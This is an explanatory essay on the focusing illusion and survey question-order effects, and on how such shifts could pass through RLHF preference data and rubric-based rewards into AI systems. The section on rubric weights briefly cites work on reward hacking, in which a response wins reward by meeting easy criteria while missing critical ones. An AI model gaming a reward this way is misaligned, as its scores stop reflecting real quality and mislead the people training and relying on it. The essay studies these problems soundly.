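# How asking about one consideration changes its weight: the focusing illusion, question order and preference data for AI

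## From a person's answers to an AI system's objective

The focusing illusion is the tendency to give a consideration more weight in an overall judgment because attention is on it. Questions can cause this by directing attention. Someone who has just answered a question about their marriage may give it more weight when next asked about their life as a whole. In survey research, a question-order effect is a change in people's answers to a question caused by the questions before it. Researchers have argued for decades about how large these effects are and when they occur.

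These effects now also matter to companies that build conversational AI systems, because they train those systems partly on people's answers about which of two replies is better, how accurate a reply is, and what an assistant ought to care about. If asking about a consideration changes the weight people give it, that change could end up in the system. Whether it does depends on how the answers become an objective.

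People's answers shape an AI system's objective mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they have the language model produce many responses, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. RLHF is now one of several training stages. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, but no program can check whether one poem about a goldfish is better than another, so developers ask people.

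### Three sources of preference data

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators. The annotator picks a point on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judge each pair. The team averages the three judgments that agree most, or discards the pair if even those lie far apart.

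On a rating form, annotators score one response at a time on named qualities. *HelpSteer* (2023), an NVIDIA dataset, used five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a five-point scale. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), describes helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so the form includes both a general question and specific questions whose subjects it partly covers. Survey researchers call these part-whole questions. Annotators can also give both ratings and comparisons in one sitting. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues reprint tell annotators to rate each of two responses on five axes and then rank the two, so annotators who follow them give ten ratings on named qualities before they compare the responses.

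A survey of stated priorities asks people in general terms what they want from AI, without showing them any responses. Their answers cannot train a reward model directly, because they contain nothing to score, but they can influence training through a written document. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a principle from a list and picks whichever of two responses fits it better, and those picks serve as pairwise data. Lambert reports that Anthropic has experimented with principles that outside groups wrote. Surveys are the least direct of the three sources, because someone has to turn the answers into principles and a model has to apply those principles to produce the training data.

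### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, written r(A) for response A. To connect numbers with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption that the log odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 1/1.45 = 0.69. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

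In training, developers work in reverse, from the known choices to scores that make those choices probable. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. Minimising the total loss over the whole dataset moves the scores towards values that match the observed frequencies. If 69% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is 0.8. Developers often discard finer judgments before training. Lambert notes that some teams collect answers on an eight-point scale and then reduce them to A or B.

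### Weights, and how they might move

Why do 69% prefer A? The usual simplification treats the overall judgment as a weighted sum,

u = sum of w_k x_k

where x_k is how well a response does on consideration k and w_k is the decision weight, meaning how much a given difference on that consideration moves the overall judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only accuracy and warmth matter. Response A scores 5 on accuracy and 2 on warmth, response B scores 3 and 4, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. Then u(A) = 4.8 and u(B) = 4.0. If u plays the part of the score, the difference of 0.8 gives A its 69%.

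If a question about warmth comes just before the comparison and raises the weight on warmth from 0.4 to 1.0, Response A's total rises to 6.0 and B's to 6.4. The difference is −0.4, and the share preferring A falls to 40%. Neither response has changed, and the annotators see them as they did before. The majority now prefers B because w_k depends on what people have just been asked.

People may not have fixed weights in their heads, and many psychologists hold that people construct a preference while answering. But in one branch of current AI training, the objective is literally a weighted sum. This branch uses rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a response. In the version that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls explicit aggregation, a language model judges each criterion separately, and a weighted combination of the results becomes the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement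 Learning* (2026) gives one such formula: a response earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the key fact, 3 for an example and −2 for a common mistake. A response that states the fact and avoids the mistake but gives no example scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. One that gives an example and avoids the mistake but omits the fact scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the weight on the example rises to 6, the order reverses, with the first response scoring 7/13 = 0.54 and the second 8/13 = 0.62. This can happen because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, a weighted sum lets a response that misses a critical criterion win the reward back by satisfying easier ones.

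Even when a rubric gives each criterion a written weight, the effective weight may differ. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad more widely on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal written weights contribute unequally to the reward. Language models also often assign the written weights. For example, one rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs a model to give each desirable criterion a weight from 1 to 5.

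### Random error and systematic shift

Annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, and developers usually deal with this by collecting many answers. One annotator may be in a hurry and another may dislike exclamation marks, but over many answers the effects of such differences cancel out. If the true share preferring A is 69%, an estimate from a hundred independent answers has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, and ten thousand answers reduce it to about half a point.

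A systematic shift does not cancel out. If the question about warmth came before every one of the ten thousand comparisons, the share will be close to 40%, and it will be estimated about as precisely as 69% would have been. Checking agreement between annotators doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of this agreement, of 0.89, which they credit to careful recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying judgments. Agreement that high rules out a great deal of random error, but one would also see it if a single form had shifted everyone's answers in the same direction.

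Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on whether annotators' answers are preferences at all, argue that the field treats too much of the inconsistency in those answers as random. They grant that this assumption is reasonable where one response is clearly better. Their counterexample comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators who contradicted themselves more often on similar prompts also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was therefore not symmetric noise around a common average. Some of the link may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The analysis does not concern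 question order, but the argument below needs only what it does show, that errors in this kind of data can lean one way.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that the effect of a question can end up in an AI system rests on a chain of four premises:

1. Asking about a consideration raises its weight in the judgment that follows.
2. Developers collect preference data by asking.
3. A learner that sees only the answers cannot separate the shift from the preference.
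4. Training on the learned score carries the shift into the system's behaviour.

An experiment can test directly whether asking about a consideration raises its weight. Researchers ask a randomly chosen half of a group, but not the other half, the specific question before the general one, then compare how strongly the consideration affects the overall judgment in each half. The premise fails if the two halves give the consideration the same weight, or if those who were asked first give it less. It also fails if the question changes x_k but not w_k. For example, people asked about warmth might find the responses warmer without giving warmth more weight. If a form asks about every consideration and all the weights rise in the same proportion, the gaps between responses widen but their order stays the same, so little harm follows.

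The premise that developers collect preference data by asking is true of only some data. Lambert describes pairs that need no annotator, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem, and signals that users give without being asked, such as how long they keep a page open. Cost also pushes developers away from human annotators. By Lambert's figures, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. The model does receive a question, often with a principle attached, but whether the question changes the weight it gives a consideration, as it would for a person, is a separate matter. Even when humans are asked, a bare request to pick the better response names no consideration. The premise therefore has to be the narrower claim that a good part of the data comes from forms or surveys that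 raise particular considerations before the overall judgment. That claim would be false if such forms were rare, or if annotators ignored the order of the items. Lambert calls the effect of small changes in the interface "not well-studied".

In the invented example, a learner that sees a 40% share for A can't tell whether the annotators give warmth a weight of 0.4 and have just been asked about it, or have always given it a weight of 1.0. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a general result of this kind for comparisons that depend on attention. The premise that the answers alone don't reveal the shift would be false if, for instance, they contained contradictions that no stable set of weights could produce and that also showed which weight had moved. The premise would be true but make no practical difference if developers had and used other information, such as a record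 of which questions each annotator saw first, with the order set at random.

Whether training passes the shift on depends partly on how strongly developers optimise the reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the system has drifted from a reference model. When this problem is solved exactly, the log odds that the system produces A rather than B equal the reference model's log odds plus (r(A) − r(B))/β, where r is the reward. Suppose the reference model produces the two equally often and β is 0.5. With the undisturbed difference of 0.8, A makes up 83% of the cases in which either response appears, and with the shifted difference of −0.4 it makes up 31%. A larger β reduces the effect of the whole reward difference, so it cannot single out the part that came from the question.

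This last premise would fail if the shift were too small to survive the penalty, if comparisons from differently ordered forms cancelled out inside the reward model, or if later stages of training overrode it. Lambert says that biases in preference data, such as a liking for long answers or flattery, pass easily to the finished model. But people like those qualities in a text, and a change in weight caused by a form might not pass on as easily. Lambert also lists as an open question whether finished models behave as the instructions to annotators specified, since the companies that could check seldom publish the material. The direct test would be to collect judgments of the same pairs under two question orders, train a reward model on each set, train a system on each reward model, and compare how the two systems behave.

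## The focusing illusion: what was found and what it means

Schkade and Kahneman introduced the term "focusing illusion" in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). They define it as a mistake in which people who judge a whole while attending to only part of it give that part too much weight relative to the rest. Showing that a weight is too high requires a correct weight to compare it with, and not every study that uses the term has one.

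Researchers use the term "focusing illusion" for two different claims. One is that people exaggerate how much a circumstance such as an illness or a pay rise will matter in a life, because they think about it more than the person living with it does. The other is that asking about a consideration raises its weight in the answer someone is giving now, which is the first premise of the argument. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* uses the term for both, citing the order of items on a questionnaire and healthy people's mistakes about how happy disabled people are. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people could mispredict badly and still give the same answers whatever the order of the questions, or the reverse.

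### Predicting how much a circumstance will matter

Schkade and Kahneman attribute misprediction to a difference in attention. Someone who has just become paraplegic or won a lottery thinks about it constantly, but later thinks mostly about other things, such as what they are eating or the latest gossip. An outsider imagining that person's life thinks about the wheelchair or the money, and so overestimates its effect.

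To test this, they gave questionnaires to 1,993 undergraduates, about 500 each at Michigan and Ohio State in the Midwest and at UCLA and UC Irvine in California. They randomly assigned each student to rate either their own life or that of a student "with your values and interests" at one of the other universities. Students first rated satisfaction with life overall, on a scale from −5 to 5, then satisfaction with 11 aspects of life, from job prospects to winter weather, and finally how important each aspect was to well-being, from 1 to 5.

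Students who rated their own lives were equally satisfied in the two regions. The gap was 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences, even though the Californians were 2.35 points happier with their climate overall and 4.03 points happier with their winters. Among students who rated someone else, Midwesterners predicted that a student like themselves would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California, and Californians predicted 0.64. Both predicted gaps are modest, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

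Schkade and Kahneman then used a mediation analysis to look for the source of the predicted advantage. They started with a regression that predicted an imagined student's overall satisfaction from the student's region, then added the ratings of one aspect at a time. If adding an aspect makes the effect of region disappear, that aspect statistically accounts for the effect. The F statistic for region was initially 26.6. It fell to 2.1 when they added satisfaction with the overall climate, 0.2 with winter weather and 0.1 with cultural opportunities, and the effect was no longer significant in any of these cases. It remained significant when they added natural beauty, social life or job prospects. The analysis can't show which belief came first. A student who already thinks Californians are happy may rate their weather and cultural opportunities more highly as a result, and Schkade and Kahneman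 acknowledge that this kind of halo effect may have influenced some of the ratings.

It is also unclear how much of the error was an error of weight. Students predicted that Californians would be between 1.27 and 2.12 points more satisfied with their cultural opportunities, but students living in the two regions barely differed in their own satisfaction. That error is about x_k, how good a life is in one respect. Equal ratings of life overall also don't prove that climate has almost no weight, because Californians may hold their lives to a higher standard, or something missing from the list may offset the benefit of the climate. The importance ratings give more direct evidence about weight. Students who judged someone in the other region rated the climate-related aspects at 3.28 on average, against 3.06 among those who judged someone in their own region. Thinking about a distant place did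 make its distinctive features seem more important, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

The same article reports a smaller study, in which 119 students estimated how paraplegics spend their time and how they feel. Those who had never known a paraplegic expected bad moods to outweigh good ones, 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative expected good moods to outweigh bad ones, 53% to 20%. Schkade and Kahneman attribute the difference to focusing, but the students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. People who know a paraplegic also know more about paraplegic life, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of information.

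*Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) compared predictions with reports more directly. Working women reported what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and estimated this percentage for people in various circumstances. The table gives the averages for the worse and the better circumstance in each pair.

| Circumstances compared | Reported bad mood (%) | Predicted bad mood (%) |
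|---|---|---|
| Household income below $20,000 / above $100,000 | 32.0 / 19.8 | 57.7 / 25.7 |
| Woman over 40, alone / married | 21.4 / 23.1 | 41.1 / 27.9 |
| Close supervision at work / no close supervision | 36.5 / 19.1 | 64.3 / 22.3 |
| No health insurance / excellent benefits | 26.6 / 22.2 | 49.7 / 19.2 |

The women predicted a gap of 32 points between low and high incomes, but the reported gap was 12 points. Most of the error was in their predictions for the worse circumstances in each pair, since their predictions for the better circumstances came within six points of the reports. The result fits the focusing account, although respondents who are told only one fact about a stranger have little else on which to base a prediction.

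Kahneman and colleagues also suggest that the standard survey question about satisfaction with life as a whole makes people think of their relative standing, and so of money. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, household income correlated at 0.32 with satisfaction with life as a whole, at 0.20 with the share of time spent in a good mood, and at only 0.06 with happiness averaged over the episodes of the previous day. If they are right, the question increases the weight people give to money, but the correlations don't establish that. People may mean something different by a satisfying life and a pleasant day.

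Later work has also weakened the idea that income hardly affects daily happiness. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, analysed more than a million real-time reports. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, and the slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it. Kahneman had earlier found that happiness levelled off, so the two reanalysed the data together with Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being*, they report that the levelling off exists only among the least happy 20% of people. People's belief that income has some effect, including at higher incomes, was therefore sounder than the 2006 article implied, although these findings don't show that people predict the effect correctly.

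The evidence that the focusing account of misprediction has the hardest time explaining comes from medicine, where healthy people tend to rate life with a chronic condition as worse than patients do. In *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) reasoned that if narrow attention causes this gap, wider attention should shrink it. They had members of the public rate life with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and think about how the condition would affect many areas of life. Over three experiments and ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings rose significantly after this exercise only once, and only slightly. Focusing may not be the main cause of the gap. But the exercise was also an imperfect way to widen attention, because every question about work or family was still about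 how the disability would affect it.

*What Would It Be Like for Me and for You?* (2009) identifies a further weakness in comparisons between patients and the public. Patients typically rate themselves, while people without the condition rate somebody else, so a gap between the ratings could come from having the condition or from judging oneself. The importance ratings in the California study don't have this problem, because all the students in that comparison were judging another person.

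### Raising a weight by asking

Kaczmarek, Enko and colleagues (2014), in *Would You Be Happier If You Looked Better?*, tested the second claim with an experiment modeled on earlier survey experiments about dating and marriage. They gave 97 students two questionnaires in separate envelopes, one on satisfaction with their bodies and one on satisfaction with their lives, in random order. The two scores correlated at 0.48 among students who answered the body questionnaire first, compared with 0.16, which was not significant, among those who answered the life questionnaire first.

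A correlation is only a rough guide to a decision weight, because it also depends on how widely people's scores vary. The regression coefficient is closer to w_k, since it measures how much life satisfaction rises with each unit of body satisfaction. For women it was 0.19 when the life question came first and 0.62 when the body question did. The difference was 0.43, with a standard error of 0.22, so a 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.86. This result only just reached significance, and Kaczmarek and colleagues had removed four outliers from the sample. They list the sample size as a limitation and propose a stronger test in which each person answers in both orders, several days apart.

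Smith, Schwarz and colleagues (2006), in *Why are you calling me?*, obtained a similar result without asking a question first. They telephoned patients with Parkinson's disease and varied only the introduction. Some patients heard that a movement disorders clinic was studying the quality of life of people with Parkinson's, and others heard that the University of Pennsylvania was studying people in the eastern United States. All the patients then rated their satisfaction, first with life and then with their health, on ten-point scales.

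Among the 151 patients in the analysis, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.34 after the general introduction and 0.63 after the one that named the disease. In the regression, each extra point of health satisfaction went with 0.28 extra points of life satisfaction in the general group and 0.58 in the Parkinson's group, so the weight of health roughly doubled. Average life satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, because patients who were dissatisfied with their health rated their lives lower when the introduction named the disease (5.77 against 6.65), while satisfied patients rated theirs somewhat higher, though not significantly.

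In a second experiment, with 98 patients, the health question came before the life question. The correlation was 0.56 after the general introduction and 0.47 after the Parkinson's one, and neither differed reliably from the earlier 0.63. Asking about health first apparently had the same effect as the Parkinson's introduction, and combining them added nothing. This inference rests partly on comparing two studies run several weeks apart. Smith and colleagues also answer the objection that people with a serious illness must always have it in mind. They write, "Nobody is a patient for 24 hours a day."

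In the California study, Schkade and Kahneman told half of their students that the survey was about well-being across the country and the other half that it was about the effect of climate on well-being. Mentioning climate, by contrast with naming the disease in Smith and colleagues' study, had no effect on how important students rated any aspect of life, in a sample more than ten times as large. Schkade and Kahneman conclude that even after a mild prompt, people don't think of climate when they evaluate their lives. A patient's own disease, named by a clinic that treats it, is a much stronger prompt. The students also rated the importance of 11 aspects in turn, which drew attention to all of them, whereas Smith and colleagues inferred the weight of health from an overall judgment. Even so, the null result rules out the simple claim that any mention of a consideration increases its importance.

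### The claim that matters for preference data

An annotator who compares two replies is judging the text on the screen, usually without predicting how happy anyone will be in a year. The most relevant evidence for pairwise comparisons and rating forms therefore comes from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and the failed climate prompt. Even if the findings on income predictions and paraplegics are entirely right, they don't establish whether an item about warmth changes a later choice. Misprediction matters more for surveys that ask people what they would want from an AI system they have not used.

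The predicted advantage of California does have a parallel in pairwise comparison, because putting two things side by side draws attention to whatever separates them. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) sets out a model of this for studies in which people choose between two profiles, for example of political candidates. An attribute stands out if the profiles lie far from their average on it. With two attributes whose original weights are α₁ and α₂, the weight of the one that stands out becomes

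α₁/(α₁ + δα₂)

where δ is a number below 1 that discounts the less noticeable attribute. If both weights start at 0.5 and δ is 0.5, they become 0.67 and 0.33. This is an assumption about how people choose, and the formula doesn't prove that annotators follow it. If they do, the effect depends on the pair and varies from one comparison to the next, whereas an item on a form stays the same for every pair, and the developer who put it there could remove it.

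### Anchoring, impact bias and new information

Other effects can produce similar answers, and they call for different remedies. One is anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their estimate towards it. If Smith and colleagues' introduction had worked as an anchor, it should have pulled everyone's life satisfaction ratings towards one value. Instead the ratings spread apart according to how people felt about their health, as we would expect if the introduction changed how much weight they gave it.

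The distinction is harder to draw when people supply the first number themselves. Someone who has just given their body a high score may start from that score when rating their life, which would raise the correlation without any change in weight. Kaczmarek and colleagues used separate envelopes and different response scales, which makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. It could not have happened in the first of Smith and colleagues' experiments, because participants gave no rating before rating their life as a whole.

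Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. Schkade and Kahneman mention research by Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson in which people greatly overestimated how long being denied tenure or going through a romantic break-up would affect them. The term refers to the error in the forecast, whatever its cause. Focusing is one possible cause, and another is failing to foresee how well one will come to terms with a loss. Focusing can also occur without a forecast, as when the patients rated the lives they were already leading.

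Learning a new fact changes what a person believes, so their judgment should change too. If an item on a form reveals that one of two replies contains a false date, the annotator ought to mark that reply down. In the weighted sum, this corrects x_k and may leave w_k unchanged. Smith and colleagues' patients all knew their diagnosis already, so the introduction taught them nothing about their health. This makes the experiment the clearest of these demonstrations that attention alone can change a weight.

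### A risk someone had forgotten

Being reminded of a fact falls between learning it and merely attending to it. Suppose an annotator is comparing two replies about ibuprofen. Reply A is clearer, but Reply B warns people with kidney disease to check with a doctor. The annotator once knew about that risk but has forgotten it, and would choose A. If the form first asks whether each reply mentions kidney disease, the annotator remembers the risk and chooses B. Is it an error to give the warning more weight after the reminder?

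There is a good case that it isn't. Before the question, the annotator gave the risk no weight only because they had forgotten it, which they would hardly defend. If asked to explain the change, they would talk about kidneys, not the form. Schkade and Kahneman note in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important.

But the form reminded annotators of only one risk. Ibuprofen can also cause stomach bleeding, and if Reply A warned about that, an annotator who had forgotten both risks would now credit only one of the warnings. Schkade and Kahneman point to a related finding about probability, the fault-tree effect. When people divide probability among the possible reasons a car won't start, they give more to the listed causes than to those left under "other causes". A reminder can therefore restore weight to a consideration that deserved some,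 but also give it more than it would have had if the annotator had been reminded of the others too.

One could try to tell these apart by reminding the annotator of the other risks too, waiting a while, and asking again. If the annotator still prefers B, the question probably brought up something they had overlooked. If they return to A, their first answer was partly due to the form mentioning only kidneys. The test assumes that people judge better with every consideration in view. That is disputable, and Schkade and Kahneman doubt that people can properly weigh what is in focus and what is in the background at the same time. The test also requires a second answer, and an ordinary preference dataset would record only that the annotator chose B.

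## Question order in surveys: when a specific question changes the general answer

Kaczmarek and colleagues modelled their body satisfaction experiment on survey research that grew out of a puzzle about marriage. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) describes two surveys with seemingly contradictory results. Turner reported in 1984 that married people rated their general happiness with life higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. Schuman and Presser, using a 1979 survey, found that asking about marriage first lowered the general answer. When the general question came first, 52.4% of married respondents called themselves "very happy", but only 38.1% did when it followed the marriage question, even though between 63% and 70% said their marriages were very happy.

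Turner's result with these part-whole questions looks like assimilation, in which a later answer moves towards what an earlier question brought to mind, here the high marks most people give their marriages. Schuman and Presser's result looks like contrast, in which the later answer moves away. Turner's evidence is weaker because he had no group that answered the general question without a prompt. Thinking about money may have lowered one group's ratings, instead of thinking about marriage raising the other's.

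### Dating and happiness

Strack and colleagues set out to produce both effects. They gave 180 first- and second-year students at the University of Illinois a short questionnaire that included the questions "How happy are you with life in general?" and "How happy are you with your dating?", each with an 11-point scale. One group answered the general question first. Another answered the dating question at the bottom of one page and the general question at the top of the next. The remaining students answered in that order too, but they read in an introduction that the researchers wanted to learn about two areas of life that may be important for well-being: happiness with dating and happiness with life in general.

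The two answers correlated at 0.16 when the general question came first and at 0.55 when the dating question came first. With the joint introduction, the correlation was 0.26, which did not differ reliably from 0.16. Each group had about 60 students, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval is about −0.10 to 0.40 for the correlation of 0.16 and about 0.34 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.55.

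The average and spread of the happiness ratings were nearly the same across the groups. The dating question apparently led students who were happy with their dating to rate their lives higher and the others lower, much as naming Parkinson's disease divided Smith and colleagues' patients. Someone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that question order made no difference.

Another possible explanation is that students who had just circled 8 for dating circled 8 again for life. To rule this out, Strack and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 180 students and asked how many times a month they went out on a date. Students wrote in a number, which they could not simply copy onto a happiness scale. The correlation between dating frequency and general happiness was −0.12 with the general question first, 0.66 with the dating question first, and 0.15 with the joint introduction.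 Later researchers usually cite the published version of this research, *Priming and communication* (1988).

Strack and colleagues attribute the rise in the correlation to accessibility. A student who has just thought about dating can recall it easily, and a question about life in general is so vague that the student has to decide what to consider. Query theory explains in more detail how the order of recall affects a judgment. But accessibility can't explain why the correlation fell again when students read the introduction, since they had thought about dating just as recently.

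### The rule against repeating oneself

To explain that part of the result, Strack and colleagues drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation try to give each other the information they need. If a colleague asks how your wife is and then how your family is, you would probably take "family" to mean the children, because you have already told them about your wife. If the colleague had first asked about your work, your answer about your family would include your wife.

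Survey respondents may reason in the same way. The joint introduction made the two questions part of one conversation, so students who had already reported on their dating seem to have taken "life in general" to mean the rest of their lives. Schuman and Presser called this subtraction. The weight on dating in the weighted sum drops towards zero because the students have answered a narrower question than the researcher intended, even though they don't care any less about dating.

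*Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991) found the same pattern with relationships. In a comparison of 100 people, satisfaction with the relationship and satisfaction with life correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the relationship question came first. In another condition, a joint introduction to the two questions led people to leave the relationship out of their general judgment.

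People can also look for a difference between questions that mean nearly the same thing. Strack and colleagues asked 40 students in Mannheim how happy they were with their lives and how satisfied they were with them. In one group of 20, the answers correlated at 0.91. In the other, an introduction described happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being, and the correlation was 0.59. The difference is statistically significant despite the small groups.

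This evidence supports subtraction less than the term "contrast" suggests. In both dating experiments, the correlation after the joint introduction was slightly higher than when the general question came first. The introduction therefore prevented assimilation but did not make the answers less correlated than they were when the general question came first. Subtraction also may not be the only cause of contrast. Researchers varied the order of two questions about abortion in surveys of 25,640 people in several countries, and found an effect even in some countries where the conditions for subtraction were absent.

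### When the average moves

A change in weight can leave the average rating unchanged, as it did in Illinois, or change it a lot. For example, two people might both rate everything in their lives except their marriages at 6 out of 10, while one rates the marriage at 9 and the other at 3. If marriage makes up a fifth of the overall judgment, their life ratings are 6.6 and 5.4. If a question raises that share to a half, the ratings become 7.5 and 4.5. If both people leave the marriage out, they both give 6. The average is 6 in all three cases.

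Suppose instead that seven people in ten have the happy marriage. The group's average life rating starts at 6.24, rises to 6.6 with assimilation and falls to 6 with subtraction. Because most married people rate their marriages highly, the same mechanism could have raised Turner's averages and lowered Schuman and Presser's. The effect on the average depends on whether the group as a whole rates the part better or worse than the rest.

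Asking first about something unpopular can make the general answer more negative. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States. The figure was 88% among those who had just been asked whether they approved of George W. Bush's performance as president. Bush was unpopular at the time, and the president's performance is part of how a country is doing.

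Political questions can also affect how people rate their own lives. Gallup measures these ratings with the Cantril Ladder, on which people place their lives between the worst and the best. Gallup collects them in more than 140 countries every year, and the *World Happiness Report* publishes the results, according to *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024). *Unpacking the Determinants of Life Satisfaction*, by Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini, reports that Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found Americans less satisfied when Gallup asked about politics before asking them to evaluate their lives, and that the groups' rankings changed because some groups reacted differently from others. A government that used such a ranking to decide who most needed help could therefore decide differently because of a question about politics.

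However, a lower average doesn't establish that people gave politics more weight. Politics may have put them in a worse mood, making them rate everything about their lives a little lower. That would be a change in x_k, while the first premise of the argument concerns w_k. The Illinois correlations are more direct evidence about that premise than a shift in a national average, although the national shift has more obvious consequences.

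### Clinton, Gore and a test of symmetry

Question order can also matter when neither question includes the other. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half answered about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* reports that 50% said yes about Clinton and 68% about Gore when each man's question came first. Clinton's figure was 57% among people who answered about Gore first. This was one of four pairs of questions in a review of order effects that David Moore published in 2002. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* notes that with about 500 people in each order, the differences in all four pairs are too large to attribute to chance.

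Wang and Busemeyer (2013) used one of Moore's examples to introduce a mathematical model of question-order effects. The model predicts that the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other will be the same in both orders. The table works through this prediction with an invented breakdown that fits Gallup's percentages and counts anyone who did not say yes as a no.

| Answers | Clinton question first (%) | Gore question first (%) |
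|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 46 | 53.5 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4 | 3.5 |
| Yes to Gore only | 14 | 14.5 |
| Yes to neither | 36 | 28.5 |
| All who said yes to Clinton | 50 | 57 |
| All who said yes to Gore | 60 | 68 |
| **Unlike answers** | **18** | **18** |

The unlike answers add up to 4 + 14 = 18% in one order and 3.5 + 14.5 = 18% in the other. Both men do better when the Gore question comes first, but only because 7.5% of people have moved from "neither" to "both". The two men's totals do not guarantee that the unlike answers stay at 18%. With the Gore question first, the same totals of 57% for Clinton and 68% for Gore could have come from 57% saying yes to both, none to Clinton only, 11% to Gore only and 32% to neither. The unlike answers would then have fallen to 11%, and the prediction would have been wrong.

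The prediction comes from quantum probability, which physicists developed for measurements whose order matters. The model represents a person's state of mind as a vector ψ of length 1. A yes to question A projects the vector with a matrix P_A, a no projects it with 1 − P_A, and question B has a matrix P_B of its own. The probability of a sequence of answers is the squared length of whatever remains. When A comes first, the two kinds of unlike answers therefore have the total probability

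‖(1 − P_B)P_Aψ‖² + ‖P_B(1 − P_A)ψ‖² = ψ · (P_A + P_B − P_AP_B − P_BP_A)ψ

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the total must be the same when B comes first. The probabilities of the individual answers can still depend on the order, because P_AP_B and P_BP_A need not be equal.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the prediction on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. They report strong support for it. Inside Science adds that it held whenever the two questions came back to back. It failed, as the researchers had expected, in a survey that placed a third question between them. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) points out that the prediction has no free parameter, so researchers could not have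 adjusted the model to fit the data. But a survey in which order makes no difference satisfies the equality automatically, so only surveys with an order effect test it.

The result does not require anything quantum in the brain, and Wang told Inside Science that the team does not claim it does. People who answer the same question twice in one sitting tend to repeat their first answer, and *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard version of the quantum model must be modified to explain both this tendency and order effects.

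An effect like the one in Illinois would violate the equality because it would change the share of people who give unlike answers. Suppose half of the students were happy with their dating and half with their lives, and they could only answer yes or no. A correlation of 0.16 would then mean that 42% gave unlike answers, and a correlation of 0.55 would mean that 22.5% did. The part-whole experiments found that asking the specific question first made people's two answers more alike, whereas the surveys that satisfy the equality show people shifting together towards yes or no. Those survey results are therefore not evidence that asking about a subject first generally raises its weight.

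### How large the effects are

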